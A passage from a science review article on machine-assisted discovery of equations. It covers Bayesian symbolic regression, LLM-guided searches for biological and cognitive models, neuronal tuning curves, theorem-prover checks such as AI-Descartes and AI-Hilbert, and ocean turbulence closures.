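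The two groups use different priors, p(m). Desmond's standard score depends only on the number and variety of symbols. Guimerà and colleagues based their prior on a collection of existing equations, so operations such as addition and exponentials are as common in the prior as in that collection.

The program explores formulas by changing them at random. From θx₁ it might move to θ + x₁, θx₁ + x₂ or θ·exp(x₂). It always accepts a change that lowers H, and it accepts one that raises H by 2 nats about 14% of the time. Over a long run, it visits each formula roughly in proportion to its probability. A scientist can then see whether one formula has most of the probability or fifty share it, and can average their predictions.

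Guimerà (2024) contrasts this with ordinary symbolic regression, where the user chooses a complexity penalty by rule of thumb. In the Bayesian method, the user chooses a prior instead. *Machine learning mathematical models for incidence estimation during pandemics*, which applies the method to epidemics, defines a formula's probability as the chance that it truly generated the data. This definition makes sense only if one of the formulas the program can write generated the data, which is a strong assumption for a cell or an epidemic.

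The probabilities can also rank formulas people have already proposed. *Roger Guimerà*, a profile by ICREA, the Catalan research institution that employs him, describes a turbulence problem for which the program rated the original 1930s approach more plausible than models from the last few years.

### The limit set by noise

The noise threshold from the pendulum example, above which no method can identify the true formula from the data alone, also comes from Guimerà's group. Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues derived it for a true formula built from a few basic functions and a finite data set. They assumed that the outputs have normally distributed errors of the same typical size. They tested the threshold on simulated data from formulas in two variables, with 25 to 400 points.

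The change was abrupt. Near the threshold, the true formula had the shortest description for only some data sets, and the selected formulas predicted new data worst.

"No method" here refers only to methods that have just the data and a general preference for some formulas over others. A biologist who knows from other experiments which substances react may still be able to pick the right formula. Quadrupling the number of data points nearly doubles the noise that the search can tolerate, and with enough points the search selects the true formula at any finite noise level.

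For an enzyme, the range of concentrations can matter more than the number of points. Suppose the rate is x/(1 + x), with K = 1. If an experiment varies x evenly from 0 to 4, the rates have a standard deviation of 0.195. If the cell keeps x between 10 and 20, where the enzyme is nearly saturated, the standard deviation is 0.012. As with the pendulums, the threshold shrinks with the spread, so it is 16 times lower for the same number of points. A biochemist can choose the concentrations in a test tube, but a living cell largely sets its own.

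The result covers formulas fitted to tables of numbers and does not extend directly to differential equations. Recovering reaction networks is probably harder, since most methods must first estimate rates of change, which magnifies the noise.

### Real measurements and a stalling enzyme

Many tests on biological problems use simulated data, including everything in SysBio-SR, but Fasel and colleagues used 21 yearly counts of lynx and hares. Saveliev, Holt and colleagues tested their system, IGSR, on six biological and medical data sets, two of them real (*Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression*, ICML 2026). On one of the real sets, which concerned how quickly patients clear the blood thinner warfarin, IGSR's average error was 0.57, compared with 0.50 for a rival system that also uses a language model and 1.67 for gradient-boosted trees. The margins of error of the two language-model systems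 overlap.

In IGSR, a language model proposes terms, and ordinary least squares fits a weighted sum of them. The program then scores each term separately. It sets that term's weight to zero, keeps the other weights as they are, and measures how much the error rises on data held back from the fit:

$$\Delta_j = \text{error without term } j \;-\; \text{error with all terms}$$

In one step in a lung cancer simulation, removing the product of tumour volume and radiotherapy dose raised the error by 197, while removing the chemotherapy dose raised it by 0.00001. IGSR normally keeps the six highest-scoring terms and gives the language model a list of the kept and dropped terms before prompting it for more. A tree search explores several lines of proposals at once.

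This feedback is more useful than LLM-SR's single score, which can show that an equation is poor but not which part is at fault. But because the other weights stay fixed, two terms that nearly duplicate each other can both look essential even though the model could do without either one. Saveliev and colleagues report that the method kept the true terms in tests with heavily overlapping candidates. The method is better at prediction than at finding the exact equation. On the 128 invented equations of LLM-SRBench, it met the benchmark's accuracy standard in 78% of runs but recovered the correct structure in about 6%.

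The second real data set concerned RNA polymerase II, the enzyme that copies genes into RNA. It often pauses along the way, and biologists only partly understand where and why. In a first round, Saveliev and colleagues gave IGSR 263 features of each site, such as the nearby DNA letters and chemical marks on the proteins that package the DNA. The resulting equations agreed with several known patterns. For a later round, they added measurements of DNA methylation, a chemical tag on the DNA itself, and asked for a formula for how strong each pause is. The part of the new equation that involves the methylation signal m was

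$$0.0878\,m - 0.2199\,\ln(1 + m)$$

Saveliev and colleagues took this to mean that methylation within genes suppresses pausing. The sum of the two opposing terms falls until m reaches 1.5 and then rises. The equation therefore supports their reading over the whole range if m is a fraction between 0 and 1, but not if m is on a scale that goes much higher.

To test the idea, they treated human colorectal cancer cells with 5-azacytidine, a drug that strips methylation from DNA, and mapped the pauses again. In two replicates, with about 3,000 pause sites per condition, pauses were more frequent and stronger than in untreated controls. The reported p-values were below 10⁻³², but they overstate the certainty because sites from the same batch of cells are not independent.

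The experiment confirmed the direction of the effect, as cells that had lost methylation paused more. It did not test the equation's coefficients, shape or other terms. It also did not show that methylation acts on the enzyme directly, because 5-azacytidine affects cells in other ways and is incorporated into RNA. The paper's appendix labels the result "Hypothesis Confirmed", but "supported", the word used in the main text, is more accurate.

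People made part of the discovery by deciding to add the methylation data, which left IGSR to find that the signal mattered and in which direction. The suppressing effect appeared in 7 of 10 repeated searches, and in 6 of 10 on an independent set of measurements, which is not overwhelming evidence. Three of the four black-box models tested on the first version of the pausing problem had errors about a third lower than IGSR's. Saveliev and colleagues recommend treating the equation as an approximation for choosing experiments, and one experiment chosen this way worked.

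## Programs that describe how animals choose and how neurons respond

IGSR worked from features that biologists can measure, such as chemical marks on DNA, but in studies of how animals learn from rewards, the most important quantities are hidden. Psychologists can record which option a rat chose and whether it got a reward, but not how much reward it expected from each option. A theory of learning has to state which quantities the animal keeps track of, how each outcome changes them, and how they lead to the next choice. Psychologists usually write such theories as short computer programs. In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) had a language model write them.

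### The task and the scoring

In a bandit task, a subject repeatedly chooses between options whose rewards change over time. The team used data from three species. People pressed one of four keys to earn between 1 and 100 points, rats poked their noses into one of two ports, and fruit flies entered one of two scented arms of a maze. According to an unsigned summary on the website Deep Paper, the data came from 862 people, 20 rats and 347 flies.

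Castro and colleagues adapted FunSearch, which runs the same kind of loop as LLM-SR. Each program receives the last choice, the last reward and its own stored variables, and returns the probability of choosing each option. An optimiser fits the program's constants, such as a learning rate, to each subject.

The search used half the subjects, and the team kept the other half for the final test. For each subject, they fitted the constants to half of the sessions, scored the program on the rest, and swapped the halves. The score is the geometric mean of the probabilities the program gave to the subject's actual choices. If it gave 80%, 50% and 40% to three such choices, the score is the cube root of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 54%. Guessing at random among the four keys scores 25%.

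For all three species, the best programs beat the best models that scientists had written. According to Deep Paper, the programs closed most of the gap between those models and recurrent neural networks, which carry a memory from one choice to the next, but the networks still performed slightly better.

*AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues, 2026), by many of the same researchers, used AlphaEvolve, a stronger search tool from Google DeepMind, and added data from monkeys and a second rat task. The table shows how many percentage points its best-fitting programs gained on held-out subjects.

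| Task | Gain over the scientists' model | Gain over a recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| People, four keys | 5.8 | −0.9 |
| Rats, two ports | 0.50 | no significant difference |
| Flies, two odours | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Monkeys, three images | 0.47 | 1.0 |
| Rats, two-step task | 1.4 | 0.17 |

Half a percentage point is a large difference over many choices. If one model gives a rat's actual choices an average probability of 70.0% and another gives them 70.5%, then 1,000 choices are about 1,200 times as likely under the second model. The networks are a weak standard for the monkeys because they did worse than even the scientists' model, probably because they had too little training data.

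### A program for human choices

Kasenberg and colleagues combined the useful parts of the programs for each task into one. For people, it takes these steps after each key press:

| Step | Known or new |
|---|---|
| Replace the value of the pressed key with the points it just earned | Resembles working memory, which earlier studies had proposed; textbook models change the value gradually |
| Move the values of the other three keys a little towards a running average of recent points | Forgetting is a known idea, but the running average is new |
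| Strengthen the tendency to repeat the pressed key, and reset this tendency to zero for the others | Habit is a known idea, but the sudden reset is new |
| Turn the values and habits into a probability for each key | Standard |

The first two steps together make an odd prediction. Suppose someone presses key A three times. Every value starts at 50, and a textbook model moves A's value 30% of the way towards each reward. In the discovered program, the running average moves 30% of the way towards each reward, and the other keys' values move 20% of the way towards that average. (These rates are only for illustration.)

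| Points earned on A | Textbook model: A, other keys | Discovered program: A, other keys |
|---|---|---|
| 90, 90, 50 | 64, 50 | 50, 58 |
| 10, 10, 50 | 36, 50 | 50, 42 |

If key A's early rewards were good, the textbook model favours staying with A, while the discovered program favours switching. If they were poor, the predictions reverse. The discovered program drops A's early rewards from A's value but keeps them in the running average, so good early rewards raise the values of the other keys.

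Kasenberg and colleagues looked for this pattern in the human data and found that the latest reward made people more likely to repeat a choice, while earlier rewards made them more likely to switch. They also confirmed a prediction of the habit reset. In standard models, the longer someone has pressed one key, the more likely they are to return to it after trying another. In the data, beyond a certain length, longer runs on one key made a return less likely.

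Neither pattern was obvious before the search, so finding them is more useful than a better score alone. But the confirmations came from the same experiment that the programs were fitted to, so they show only that the older models missed something in these data, not that people would behave this way in a different experiment.

Reading the code was also not enough to understand it. When the researchers read the programs for human choices, the update for the pressed key looked like the textbook rule. They had to change parts of the programs and check whether the fit got worse to find out that the update could simply overwrite the old value.

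### Length against fit

A search that rewards only fit produces long programs. On average, the best-fitting programs had 2.7 times as many lines as the scientists' models and 3.2 times as many stored variables, and they were repetitive and hard to follow. Kasenberg and colleagues therefore ran a second search that rewarded simplicity. They measured complexity by Halstead effort, an old estimate of how much work a programmer needs to understand some code:

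$$E = N \log_2(\eta_1 + \eta_2) \times \frac{\eta_1}{2} \cdot \frac{N_2}{\eta_2}$$

Here η₁ is the number of distinct operators, η₂ the number of distinct variables and constants, N₂ the number of times they appear, and N the total number of symbols, counting repeats. The textbook update, q = q + a × (r − q), has four operators and five appearances of three variables, so its effort is about 84 if brackets do not count. The update q = r, which overwrites the old value, has an effort of 2.4.

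The second search rejected any program whose score fell below a floor. The team set each floor by how much of the gain over the scientists' model a program had to keep:

| Program | Share of the gain it had to keep | Effort, relative to the best-fitting program | What the team could understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-fitting | no floor | 100% | very little without great effort |
| High floor | 90% | 30% | often not all of it |
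| Medium floor | 75% | 14% | all of it, with moderate effort |
| Low floor | 50% | 10% | all of it, readily |

The low-floor programs fit on one page and were on average simpler than the scientists' models, with 59% of the effort. Of all 58 programs the team tested, 54 still predicted significantly better than the scientists' models. So the scientists' models were not on the Pareto front for most of these tasks, and a better fit did not require more code.

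Achieving the last 10 to 25% of the gain makes the programs harder to read. The readers were the researchers who ran the search, and several had built earlier models of the same behaviour, so a newcomer would probably find the program in every row harder to read. Halstead effort counts only symbols, so a second language model rewrote each simplified program with clearer names and comments. A program then checked that the rewritten code gave the same outputs on 100 random runs of ten choices each.

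### What changes when the theory is a program

Symbolic regression needs a column of data for each variable in the formula, whereas a program can define its own variables. This suits the study of learning, but nobody can measure those variables to check whether they exist. Two programs with different variables can also predict the same choices, just as different reaction networks could predict the same run.

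A feature that appears in repeated searches is less likely to be an accident of one run. In the monkey task, the experimenters sometimes replaced one of the three images with a new one. Older models added a bonus to the new image's expected reward, so the bonus had to fade at the same rate as any other reward. These models underestimated how strongly monkeys initially preferred new images. Eight of the nine simplified programs outperformed them by tracking novelty in a separate variable, and all nine made choices more random when the images had similar values. By contrast, only two of the programs for humans had the sudden habit reset. Agreement between searches is weaker evidence about the brain, because every search used the same data and the same language model.

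The language model's training data also included the psychology literature, and some prompts told it to use common ideas from that literature. The presence of value learning and habit in the programs therefore adds little new evidence for either. The new features are more interesting because they depart from that literature.

The fly results need particular caution. Each fly took part in only one session, so Kasenberg and colleagues fitted one set of constants to all the flies. The resulting programs have learning rates that change during the session. *Excessive Flexibility?* describes how a recurrent network can adapt to differences between individuals as it processes their choices. A network can therefore beat a model that has the right mechanism but the same constants for everyone. A program with a changing learning rate might adapt in the same way, so the change could reflect differences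 between flies that the shared constants ignored.

Kasenberg and colleagues say there is no guarantee their programs match the brain's mechanisms, and they treat the programs as hypotheses for new experiments. For example, if monkeys do track novelty separately, some neurons should respond to novelty and others to expected reward. The 2026 study supports the 2025 one, but largely the same group did both, so it is not an independent replication.

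Other researchers get short theories of learning without long programs. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* analyses networks of one to four units, which are small enough to study as dynamical systems and often outperform classical models on six reward-learning tasks. *Data-driven equation discovery reveals nonlinear reinforcement learning in humans* (2025) selects terms from a candidate library, as SINDy does, to form a single equation in which expected rewards change nonlinearly.

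### A sharper tuning curve

Neuroscientist Kenneth Harris's group at University College London used a similar search to find a single formula. Neurons in a mouse's primary visual cortex respond most strongly to stripes at a particular angle, and a neuron's tuning curve gives its response at each angle. The standard formula for this curve is built from Gaussians (smooth, bell-shaped bumps). *Characterizing neuronal population geometry with AI equation discovery* describes a conflict between this formula and recordings of many neurons at once. The recorded activity was high-dimensional, meaning that it takes many separate patterns to describe it, but smooth tuning curves imply only a few.

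In the search, a language model wrote programs that predicted single neurons' responses, and its prompts included plots of where earlier attempts had missed. The Transmitter's *How to collaborate with AI*, an essay by the lab, reports that the search took 45 minutes, tested a few hundred formulas and cost $8.25. The main change to the Gaussian was to its exponent:

$$e^{-(d/\sigma)^2} \quad \longrightarrow \quad e^{-(d/\sigma)^p}$$

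Here d is the distance from the neuron's preferred angle, σ sets the width of the bump, and p is a new constant for each neuron. Scientists in other fields call the new form a stretched exponential. Harris (2025) reports that most cells had p near 1, which gives the curve a sharp peak. When σ is 20 degrees, the response to stripes 2 degrees from the preferred angle is 1% below its peak under the Gaussian and 10% below when p is 1.

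The new formula fitted single neurons only modestly better, because the improvement was confined to angles near the peak, but the difference for the population was large. If many neurons have the same tuning curve centred on different angles, their joint activity is a sum of waves around the circle, and the variance in each wave is the square of its amplitude in the tuning curve. A curve with a sharp point contains many short waves, which are almost absent from a smooth bump. For the 20-degree curve, the variance falls about 14-fold between the 10th wave and the 20th when p is 1, compared with more than 80-million-fold for the Gaussian.

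Harris and colleagues proved the general rule. When p is below 2, the variance in the n-th pattern falls roughly as

$$n^{-2(p+1)}$$

With p = 1, the exponent is 4, close to the value measured in the recordings. The same formula accounted for high-dimensional activity in head-direction cells, which respond to the direction an animal is facing.

This is better evidence than a good fit would be. *AI-Discovered Tuning Equations Explain High-Dimensional Population Codes* (2026) reports that the search used only single-neuron tuning curves, so the formula predicted a property of the population that played no part in choosing it. The lab itself judged that the formula matches the population data "almost perfectly". Experimenters can test only a limited number of angles, so the recordings probably cannot distinguish a true point from a very tight curve. The exact rule holds for the formula, but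 for real neurons it holds only down to the finest spacing of angles measured.

The proof was possible because the search returned a formula short enough for researchers to work out by hand how its exponent affects the whole population. Kasenberg and colleagues, by contrast, had to simulate choices from their best-fitting programs to see what behaviour the programs produced. People also did much of the work on the tuning curves. They chose the question, the data and the score, and recognised why a slightly better fit near the peak mattered. They already knew that a high-dimensional code requires tuning curves that are not perfectly smooth, but had not told the language model. In its essay, the lab calls the formula obvious in retrospect and the language model a source of "relentless, moderately clever trial-and-error".

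## AI-Descartes and AI-Hilbert: checking formulas against axioms

Harris's group worked out by hand what its formula for single neurons implied for a whole population. Physicists also reason in the opposite direction and ask whether a new formula follows from laws they already accept. This check can decide between formulas that fit the data about equally well. For pendulums between 0.9 and 1.2 metres long, T = L + 1.00 fits the periods about as well as the square-root law, but only the square-root law follows from Newton's mechanics.

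*AI Descartes* (Cornelio, Dash and colleagues, 2021; journal version 2023) describes a system that makes this check automatically. Symbolic regression first proposes several formulas that fit the data. KeYmaera X, an automated theorem prover, then tries to derive each one from the background theory, the accepted laws written as axioms.

### Kepler's third law

Kepler's third law gives the period p of two bodies in orbit around each other, in terms of their masses and the distance d between them:

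$$p = \sqrt{\frac{4\pi^2 d^3}{G(m_1+m_2)}}$$

The team wrote the background theory as six equations, and added that all masses, distances and periods are positive.

| Axiom | Meaning |
|---|---|
| m₁d₁ = m₂d₂ | The bodies circle a common centre of mass, at distances d₁ and d₂ |
| d = d₁ + d₂ | These distances add up to the distance between the bodies |
| F_g = Gm₁m₂/d² | Gravity |
| F_c = m₂d₂ω² | Centrifugal force at angular speed ω |
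| F_g = F_c | The two forces balance |
| p = 2π/ω | Period and angular speed |

A person can derive the law in a few lines. Balancing the forces gives Gm₁/d² = d₂ω². The first two axioms give d₂ = m₁d/(m₁ + m₂), so ω² = G(m₁ + m₂)/d³. The last axiom then converts ω to the period.

The data contained masses, distances and periods, but no forces. One set covered the eight planets of the solar system, a second added 12 planets of other stars, and a third listed pairs of stars orbiting each other. None of the formulas that symbolic regression proposed could be derived from the axioms, mainly because the method fits constants to imperfect measurements. In years, solar masses and astronomical units (the distance from the earth to the sun), the period of a pair of stars is √(d³/(m₁ + m₂)). The nearest candidate had 0.9967m₁ in place of m₁, which a theorem prover treats as a different formula.

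The team therefore measured how far each candidate was from a derivable one. The axioms determine the period for any masses and distance, even if nobody has solved them for p. The prover can use this to put a limit on the reasoning error:

$$\beta(f) = \max_{x}\; \frac{|f(x) - f_{\mathcal{B}}(x)|}{|f_{\mathcal{B}}(x)|}$$

Here f is the candidate and f_B is the value that the axioms imply. The maximum can run over the measured points or over the whole range between them. These are the results for the pairs of stars:

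| Candidate for the period | Largest error against the data | Reasoning error at the data points | Reasoning error over the whole range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(d²m₁²) + 1/(dm₂²) − m₁³m₂² + √(0.4787d³/m₂ + d²m₂²) | 0.15% | 0.50% | prover ran out of time |
| (√(d³) + m₁³m₂/√d) / √(m₁ + m₂) | 0.31% | 0.31% | prover ran out of time |
| √(d³/(0.9967m₁ + m₂)) | 0.53% | 0.08% | 0.20% |

Of the three formulas, the one that fits the data best is the furthest from the theory. For two stars, each as heavy as the sun and one astronomical unit apart, it gives a period of 2.2 years, while Kepler's law gives 0.71. The formula closest to the theory fits worst, but measurement errors probably cause most of its misfit.

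Another test widens the range of one variable tenfold and checks whether the reasoning error grows. This test revealed a flaw in the best formula for the solar system, √(0.1319d³), which leaves out the masses. The formula works there because every planet orbits the same star and even Jupiter has only a thousandth of the sun's mass. For a star ten times as heavy, it would give periods about three times too long.

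Choosing by reasoning error gave the right formula, whereas choosing by fit alone would have given a wrong one. However, the reasoning error compares each candidate with the formula that the axioms already imply, so it saves little effort when the derivation is as short as this one.

### Moving clocks and gas on a surface

According to special relativity, a clock moving at speed v runs slow by a fraction 1 − √(1 − v²/c²), where c is the speed of light. Cornelio and colleagues used seven measurements from atomic clocks moving at up to 36 metres per second, which slows a clock by a few parts in 10¹⁵. Symbolic regression returned −0.00563v² in parts per 10¹⁵ instead of Einstein's formula, which is almost exactly −0.00556v² at such speeds. The prover confirmed that the returned formula stays within 2% of the derivable value from 37 metres per second up to a third of the speed of light. Another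 candidate fitted the measurements better, but the prover could confirm the same accuracy only up to 109 metres per second, and that candidate becomes infinite at 1 metre per second.

The third problem came from chemistry. Irving Langmuir's equation gives the amount of gas q that sticks to a surface at pressure p:

$$q = \frac{q_{\max} K p}{1 + K p}$$

Langmuir's adsorption law has the same form as the Michaelis–Menten law, and it follows from five axioms: a surface has a fixed number of sites; gas lands at a rate proportional to the pressure and the number of empty sites; gas leaves at a rate proportional to the number of occupied sites; the two rates are equal; and the amount adsorbed, q, equals the number of occupied sites. A fitted formula contains numbers where the theory has symbols, so the prover searched for any positive constants that would make the formula follow from the axioms.

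| Data | Formula for q | Largest error | Proved from the axioms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methane on mica | p/(0.00927p + 0.0759) | 12.6% | yes |
| Methane on mica | (p² + 2p − 1)/(0.00888p² + 0.118p) | 4.9% | ran out of time |
| Isobutane on silicalite | p/(0.709p + 0.157) | 51% | yes |
| Isobutane on silicalite | (1.74p² + 7.61p)/(p² + 9.29p + 0.129) | 10% | ran out of time |

For methane, the better-fitting formula is physically impossible because it gives a negative amount of gas at pressures below about 0.4. Comparing the formula with the data could not show this, since the lowest measured pressure was 2.7.

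For isobutane, the provable formula is off by half at the lowest pressure. A better rival formula has the form that theory predicts for a surface with two kinds of site, although the prover could not confirm the match in time. The axioms are probably at fault, because they assume that all sites are alike. A proof is therefore only useful if someone has checked that the axioms suit the material.

### AI-Hilbert: finding the formula and the proof together

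AI-Descartes checks formulas against the axioms only after symbolic regression has proposed them, so the axioms cannot help if the regression missed the right formula. *Evolving Scientific Discovery by Unifying Data and Background Knowledge with AI Hilbert* (Cory-Wright, Cornelio and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2024) presents a system, AI-Hilbert, that uses the data and the axioms in a single search. It requires every axiom and every law to be a polynomial equation or inequality.

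Each result comes with a certificate, which is a list of multipliers showing how to combine the axioms into the law. For example, a falling ball covers a distance s = vt, where v is its average speed, and v = gt/2. Written as expressions that equal zero, these axioms are s − vt and v − gt/2. Multiply the first by 1 and the second by t, then add them:

$$1\cdot(s - vt) \;+\; t\cdot\left(v - \tfrac{1}{2}gt\right) \;=\; s - \tfrac{1}{2}gt^2$$

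The speed cancels out. Both axioms equal zero, so the right-hand side must also equal zero, which gives s = gt²/2. The multipliers 1 and t are the certificate. Finding them can be hard, but anyone can check them by multiplying out the brackets, without trusting the program that found them. A proof assistant such as Lean, which checks formal proofs step by step, could also do this because the check is only algebra.

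Kepler's law works the same way. With the period rescaled so that ωp = 1, one certificate is:

| Axiom, as an expression that equals zero | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| (d₁ + d₂)²F_g − Gm₁m₂ | −p² |
| F_g − F_c | p²(d₁ + d₂)² |
| F_c − m₂d₂ω² | p²(d₁ + d₂)² |
| ωp − 1 | m₂d₂(ωp + 1)(d₁ + d₂)² |
| m₁d₁ − m₂d₂ | −d₂² |

Adding the products cancels the forces and ω and leaves Gm₁m₂p² − m₁d₁d₂² − m₂d₁²d₂ − 2m₂d₁d₂² = 0. This equation is Kepler's third law in an unfamiliar form.

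AI-Hilbert treats the coefficients of the law and of the multipliers as unknown numbers. The law must match the combined axioms term by term, and this gives linear equations that standard software can solve. Among the possible laws q, the program looks for the one that minimises

$$\sum_{i} |q(x_i)| \;+\; \lambda \cdot \text{distance}(q,\ \text{axioms})$$

The first part is zero if every data point satisfies the law exactly. The distance is the size of the part of q that the axioms cannot produce, and λ sets the weight of the theory relative to the data. The law must contain the variable the user wants to explain and leave out unmeasured variables, such as the forces. The multipliers of any inequality axioms must be sums of squares, which are never negative.

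Cory-Wright and colleagues report that AI-Hilbert recovered all 17 laws they tried. These include Kepler's third law, time dilation, the flow of a liquid through a pipe, escape velocity, the Hall effect, Compton scattering, the power radiated by an oscillating charge, a particle decay, a relativistic collision and six equations from the *Feynman Lectures*. Another was the power that two orbiting bodies radiate as gravitational waves, one of two equations that AI Feynman had failed to recover. AI-Hilbert used no data for this one, deriving it from Kepler's law, a simplified form of general relativity and a trigonometric identity. Setting up the problem took four hours on a machine with 640 gigabytes of memory, and solving it took seven seconds.

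On the same 17 problems, PySR found ten laws and AI Feynman seven, even when constants did not have to match exactly. The comparison with AI-Hilbert is unfair because PySR and AI Feynman received only data, usually ten slightly noisy points, while AI-Hilbert also received axioms that implied the answer. One of the 17 laws was also an inequality, which PySR and AI Feynman cannot express.

### A wrong axiom and a missing one

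Data become essential when the axioms are faulty. For time dilation, Cory-Wright and colleagues added a false Newtonian axiom, which treats light from a moving source like a ball thrown from a moving train. They required AI-Hilbert to use at most five of the six axioms and to leave out either the Newtonian one or the relativistic one that contradicts it. Given clock measurements, it kept the relativistic axiom and returned Einstein's formula in six seconds. The choice was easy because there were only two options, and one was known to be wrong.

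In the Kepler test, the false axiom was a formula AI-Descartes had proposed for planets that leaves out the mass of the lighter body. AI-Hilbert could again use only five of the six axioms, but this time the team did not indicate which one to suspect. Using measurements of binary stars, where both masses matter, it returned the correct law.

The team then removed true axioms and counted how many noise-free data points AI-Hilbert needed to make up for them. With all five axioms it needed none, without the centre-of-mass axiom it needed 46, and with no axioms it needed 71. Below these thresholds it returned wrong laws that fitted the points almost perfectly. Real measurements contain noise, so an actual experiment would probably need more points.

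### Finding the missing axiom

A formula may fail to follow from a theory because the theory is incomplete. The standard account of the Big Bang, for instance, predicts three times as much lithium as astronomers observe. In *AI Noether*, Srivastava, Dash and colleagues (2025) start from such a mismatch and look for an axiom that would remove it.

AI-Noether received Kepler's law and four of the five Kepler axioms, with the law of gravitation left out. It combines these equations and splits their solutions into families, just as xy = 0 splits into x = 0 and y = 0. Some families are useless, such as those in which a mass is zero. The program tests the equations that define each family and keeps those that would make Kepler's law derivable if added to the known axioms. Only one passed, F_g(d₁ + d₂)² = Gm₁m₂, which is Newton's law of gravitation. AI-Noether needed no data on forces to find it.

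In nine physics theories, AI-Noether recovered a single missing axiom in almost every case. When Srivastava and colleagues removed two or three at once, it succeeded in 37 of 100 cases. It can also return several candidates. When they removed the axiom ωp = 1, it proposed both ωp = 1 and ωp = −1, and a person has to reject the second because a period cannot be negative.

All of these tests started from exact laws. Suppose AI-Noether instead received the formula with 0.9967m₁ that symbolic regression found. The remaining axioms would then require a gravitational force of

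$$F_g = \frac{G m_1 m_2}{d^2}\cdot\frac{0.9967\,m_1 + m_2}{m_1 + m_2}$$

The extra factor comes entirely from measurement error, but it enters the algebra as if it were part of the physical law. Someone would have to round the constant to 1 first, and for an unknown law it may not be obvious that rounding is right.

### Would relativity have passed?

Requiring formulas to be derivable favours whatever theory is accepted. Cornelio and colleagues tested this with the clock data by replacing the relativistic axiom with the Newtonian one. The resulting theory is consistent and implies that moving clocks keep the same time as stationary ones. Every candidate formula failed against it, including −0.00563v², which is nearly right. A system that kept only derivable formulas would have discarded the evidence for relativity.

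The team argues that such a failure counts against the axioms when the formulas fit the measurements well. This reasoning is sound, and AI-Hilbert automates it by using the data to choose which axioms to drop. But in both experiments, someone had already done the hard part by including Einstein's axiom in the list of options.

AI-Noether can propose an axiom that nobody has listed, but only after someone has removed the incorrect one. If the Newtonian axiom stays in alongside the time-dilation formula, the only solution is v = 0, meaning the clock does not move. When Srivastava and colleagues removed one axiom of the relativistic theory at a time, AI-Noether recovered every one. A physicist could therefore remove each axiom of a doubtful theory in turn and see which replacement makes sense. This would be practical for five axioms but much harder for a large theory with several faults.

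A law can also be derivable from axioms and still be false. One of AI-Hilbert's 17 results is a Bell inequality, which concerns three quantities that can each be +1 or −1. At least two must always agree, so the probabilities of agreement for the three pairs add to at least 1. The proof holds for any quantities with a joint probability distribution, but experiments on quantum particles violate the inequality.

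When a formula conflicts with the axioms, the axioms may be wrong or incomplete, as the galaxy data show. Newton's laws and the visible matter together imply that g_obs = g_bar, which rules out every formula that fits the outer parts of galaxies. Either adding dark matter or changing the law of gravity would repair the theory. Reporting a formula's distance from theory alongside its fit therefore makes more sense than discarding every formula that can't be derived.

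### Sciences without axioms

In all these tests, people chose a few axioms that they knew would be enough, or nearly enough, to imply the law. Cornelio and colleagues acknowledge that few axioms exist in machine-readable form, even in physics, and in 2021 they judged the tools for extracting them from textbooks inadequate. AI-Hilbert and AI-Noether also only work with polynomials. They can handle an enzyme's rate law, because multiplying by the denominator gives a polynomial. They can't handle the stretched exponential for neurons unless someone approximates it, and differential equations usually require someone to work out the derivatives first. AI-Hilbert also failed on problems with more than 15 variables when the multipliers had a degree of 20 or more.

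*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) presents AI-Descartes and AI-Hilbert as examples of the reasoning that future AI scientists will need. This is plausible for physics and engineering, but no accepted axioms imply how often an enzyme pauses on a gene or which key a person will press next, so a biologist or psychologist would have no axioms to give the prover.

Researchers in these fields often do know some properties that a formula should have. For example, growth should stop at extreme temperatures, and an amount of gas should never be negative. In *Prior-Guided Symbolic Regression*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) build their system, PG-SR, around such properties. They call symbolic regression's tendency to return formulas that fit noisy data but break scientific principles the "Pseudo-Equation Trap". A language model lists relevant facts about the problem, and human experts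 discard the doubtful ones. The model then turns the rest into short programs that test a formula, much like the validity checks in SciLaws-Bench. The search resembles LLM-SR's, but it penalises formulas that fail a test, lightly at first and more heavily later.

On the bacterial growth problem from LLM-SR's developers, PG-SR had an error of 0.0013 inside the training range and 0.0016 outside it. Xiao and colleagues then made it discard every formula that failed a test from the start. The error inside the range hardly changed, but the error outside it rose to 0.30. They think strict rejection cut off routes to better formulas. The surviving formulas had presumably passed every test, so passing them did not guarantee good predictions.

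They also gave PG-SR false rules, under which the bacteria grow best at 15 °C and pH 4 instead of 37 °C and pH 7. Its predictions were about as good as with no rules, so in this case the data largely outweighed the false rules. This is reassuring, but it comes from one test problem with an invented growth law, and the paper reports the best of several runs.

The paper also claims a theoretical guarantee against pseudo-equations, but this claim is too strong. The proof shows that narrowing the search cannot loosen a standard upper limit on prediction error, and it assumes that the true formula passes every test. If the experts' rules are wrong, PG-SR may penalise the true formula.

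PG-SR still needs experts to vet the rules for each new problem. Xiao and colleagues hope to train language models to write the rules without this help. The same kind of model would then propose the formulas and write the rules for judging them, so a mistaken belief about the science could affect both and go undetected.

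## Turbulence, clouds and proteins: what a short equation costs in accuracy

Climate scientists start from accepted equations of motion that govern air and water everywhere, but no computer can solve them for the whole planet in full detail. A typical climate model divides the ocean into cells 25 to 100 kilometres wide and keeps one value of each quantity per cell. Ocean eddies are 10 to 100 kilometres across, so the model misses many of them, even though they hold most of the ocean's kinetic energy and help to carry its heat, carbon and oxygen. Modellers therefore add a formula, called a closure, that estimates the effect of the missing eddies from the cell averages. A neural network can also estimate this effect, so closures are a good way to measure how much accuracy is lost by using a readable equation instead.

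### A formula for the missing eddies

The equations of motion contain products of velocities, and the average of a product differs from the product of the averages. Suppose a current rises steadily from 0 on one side of a cell to 0.6 metres per second on the other. The average speed is 0.3, and its square is 0.09, but the average of the squared speed is 0.12. The model knows only the 0.09. The missing 0.03 is the subgrid stress, and for a current u that changes at a steady rate across a cell of width Δ it is exactly

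$$\tau = \frac{\Delta^2}{12}\left(\frac{du}{dx}\right)^2$$

Real currents change less evenly, so the formula is then only an approximation.

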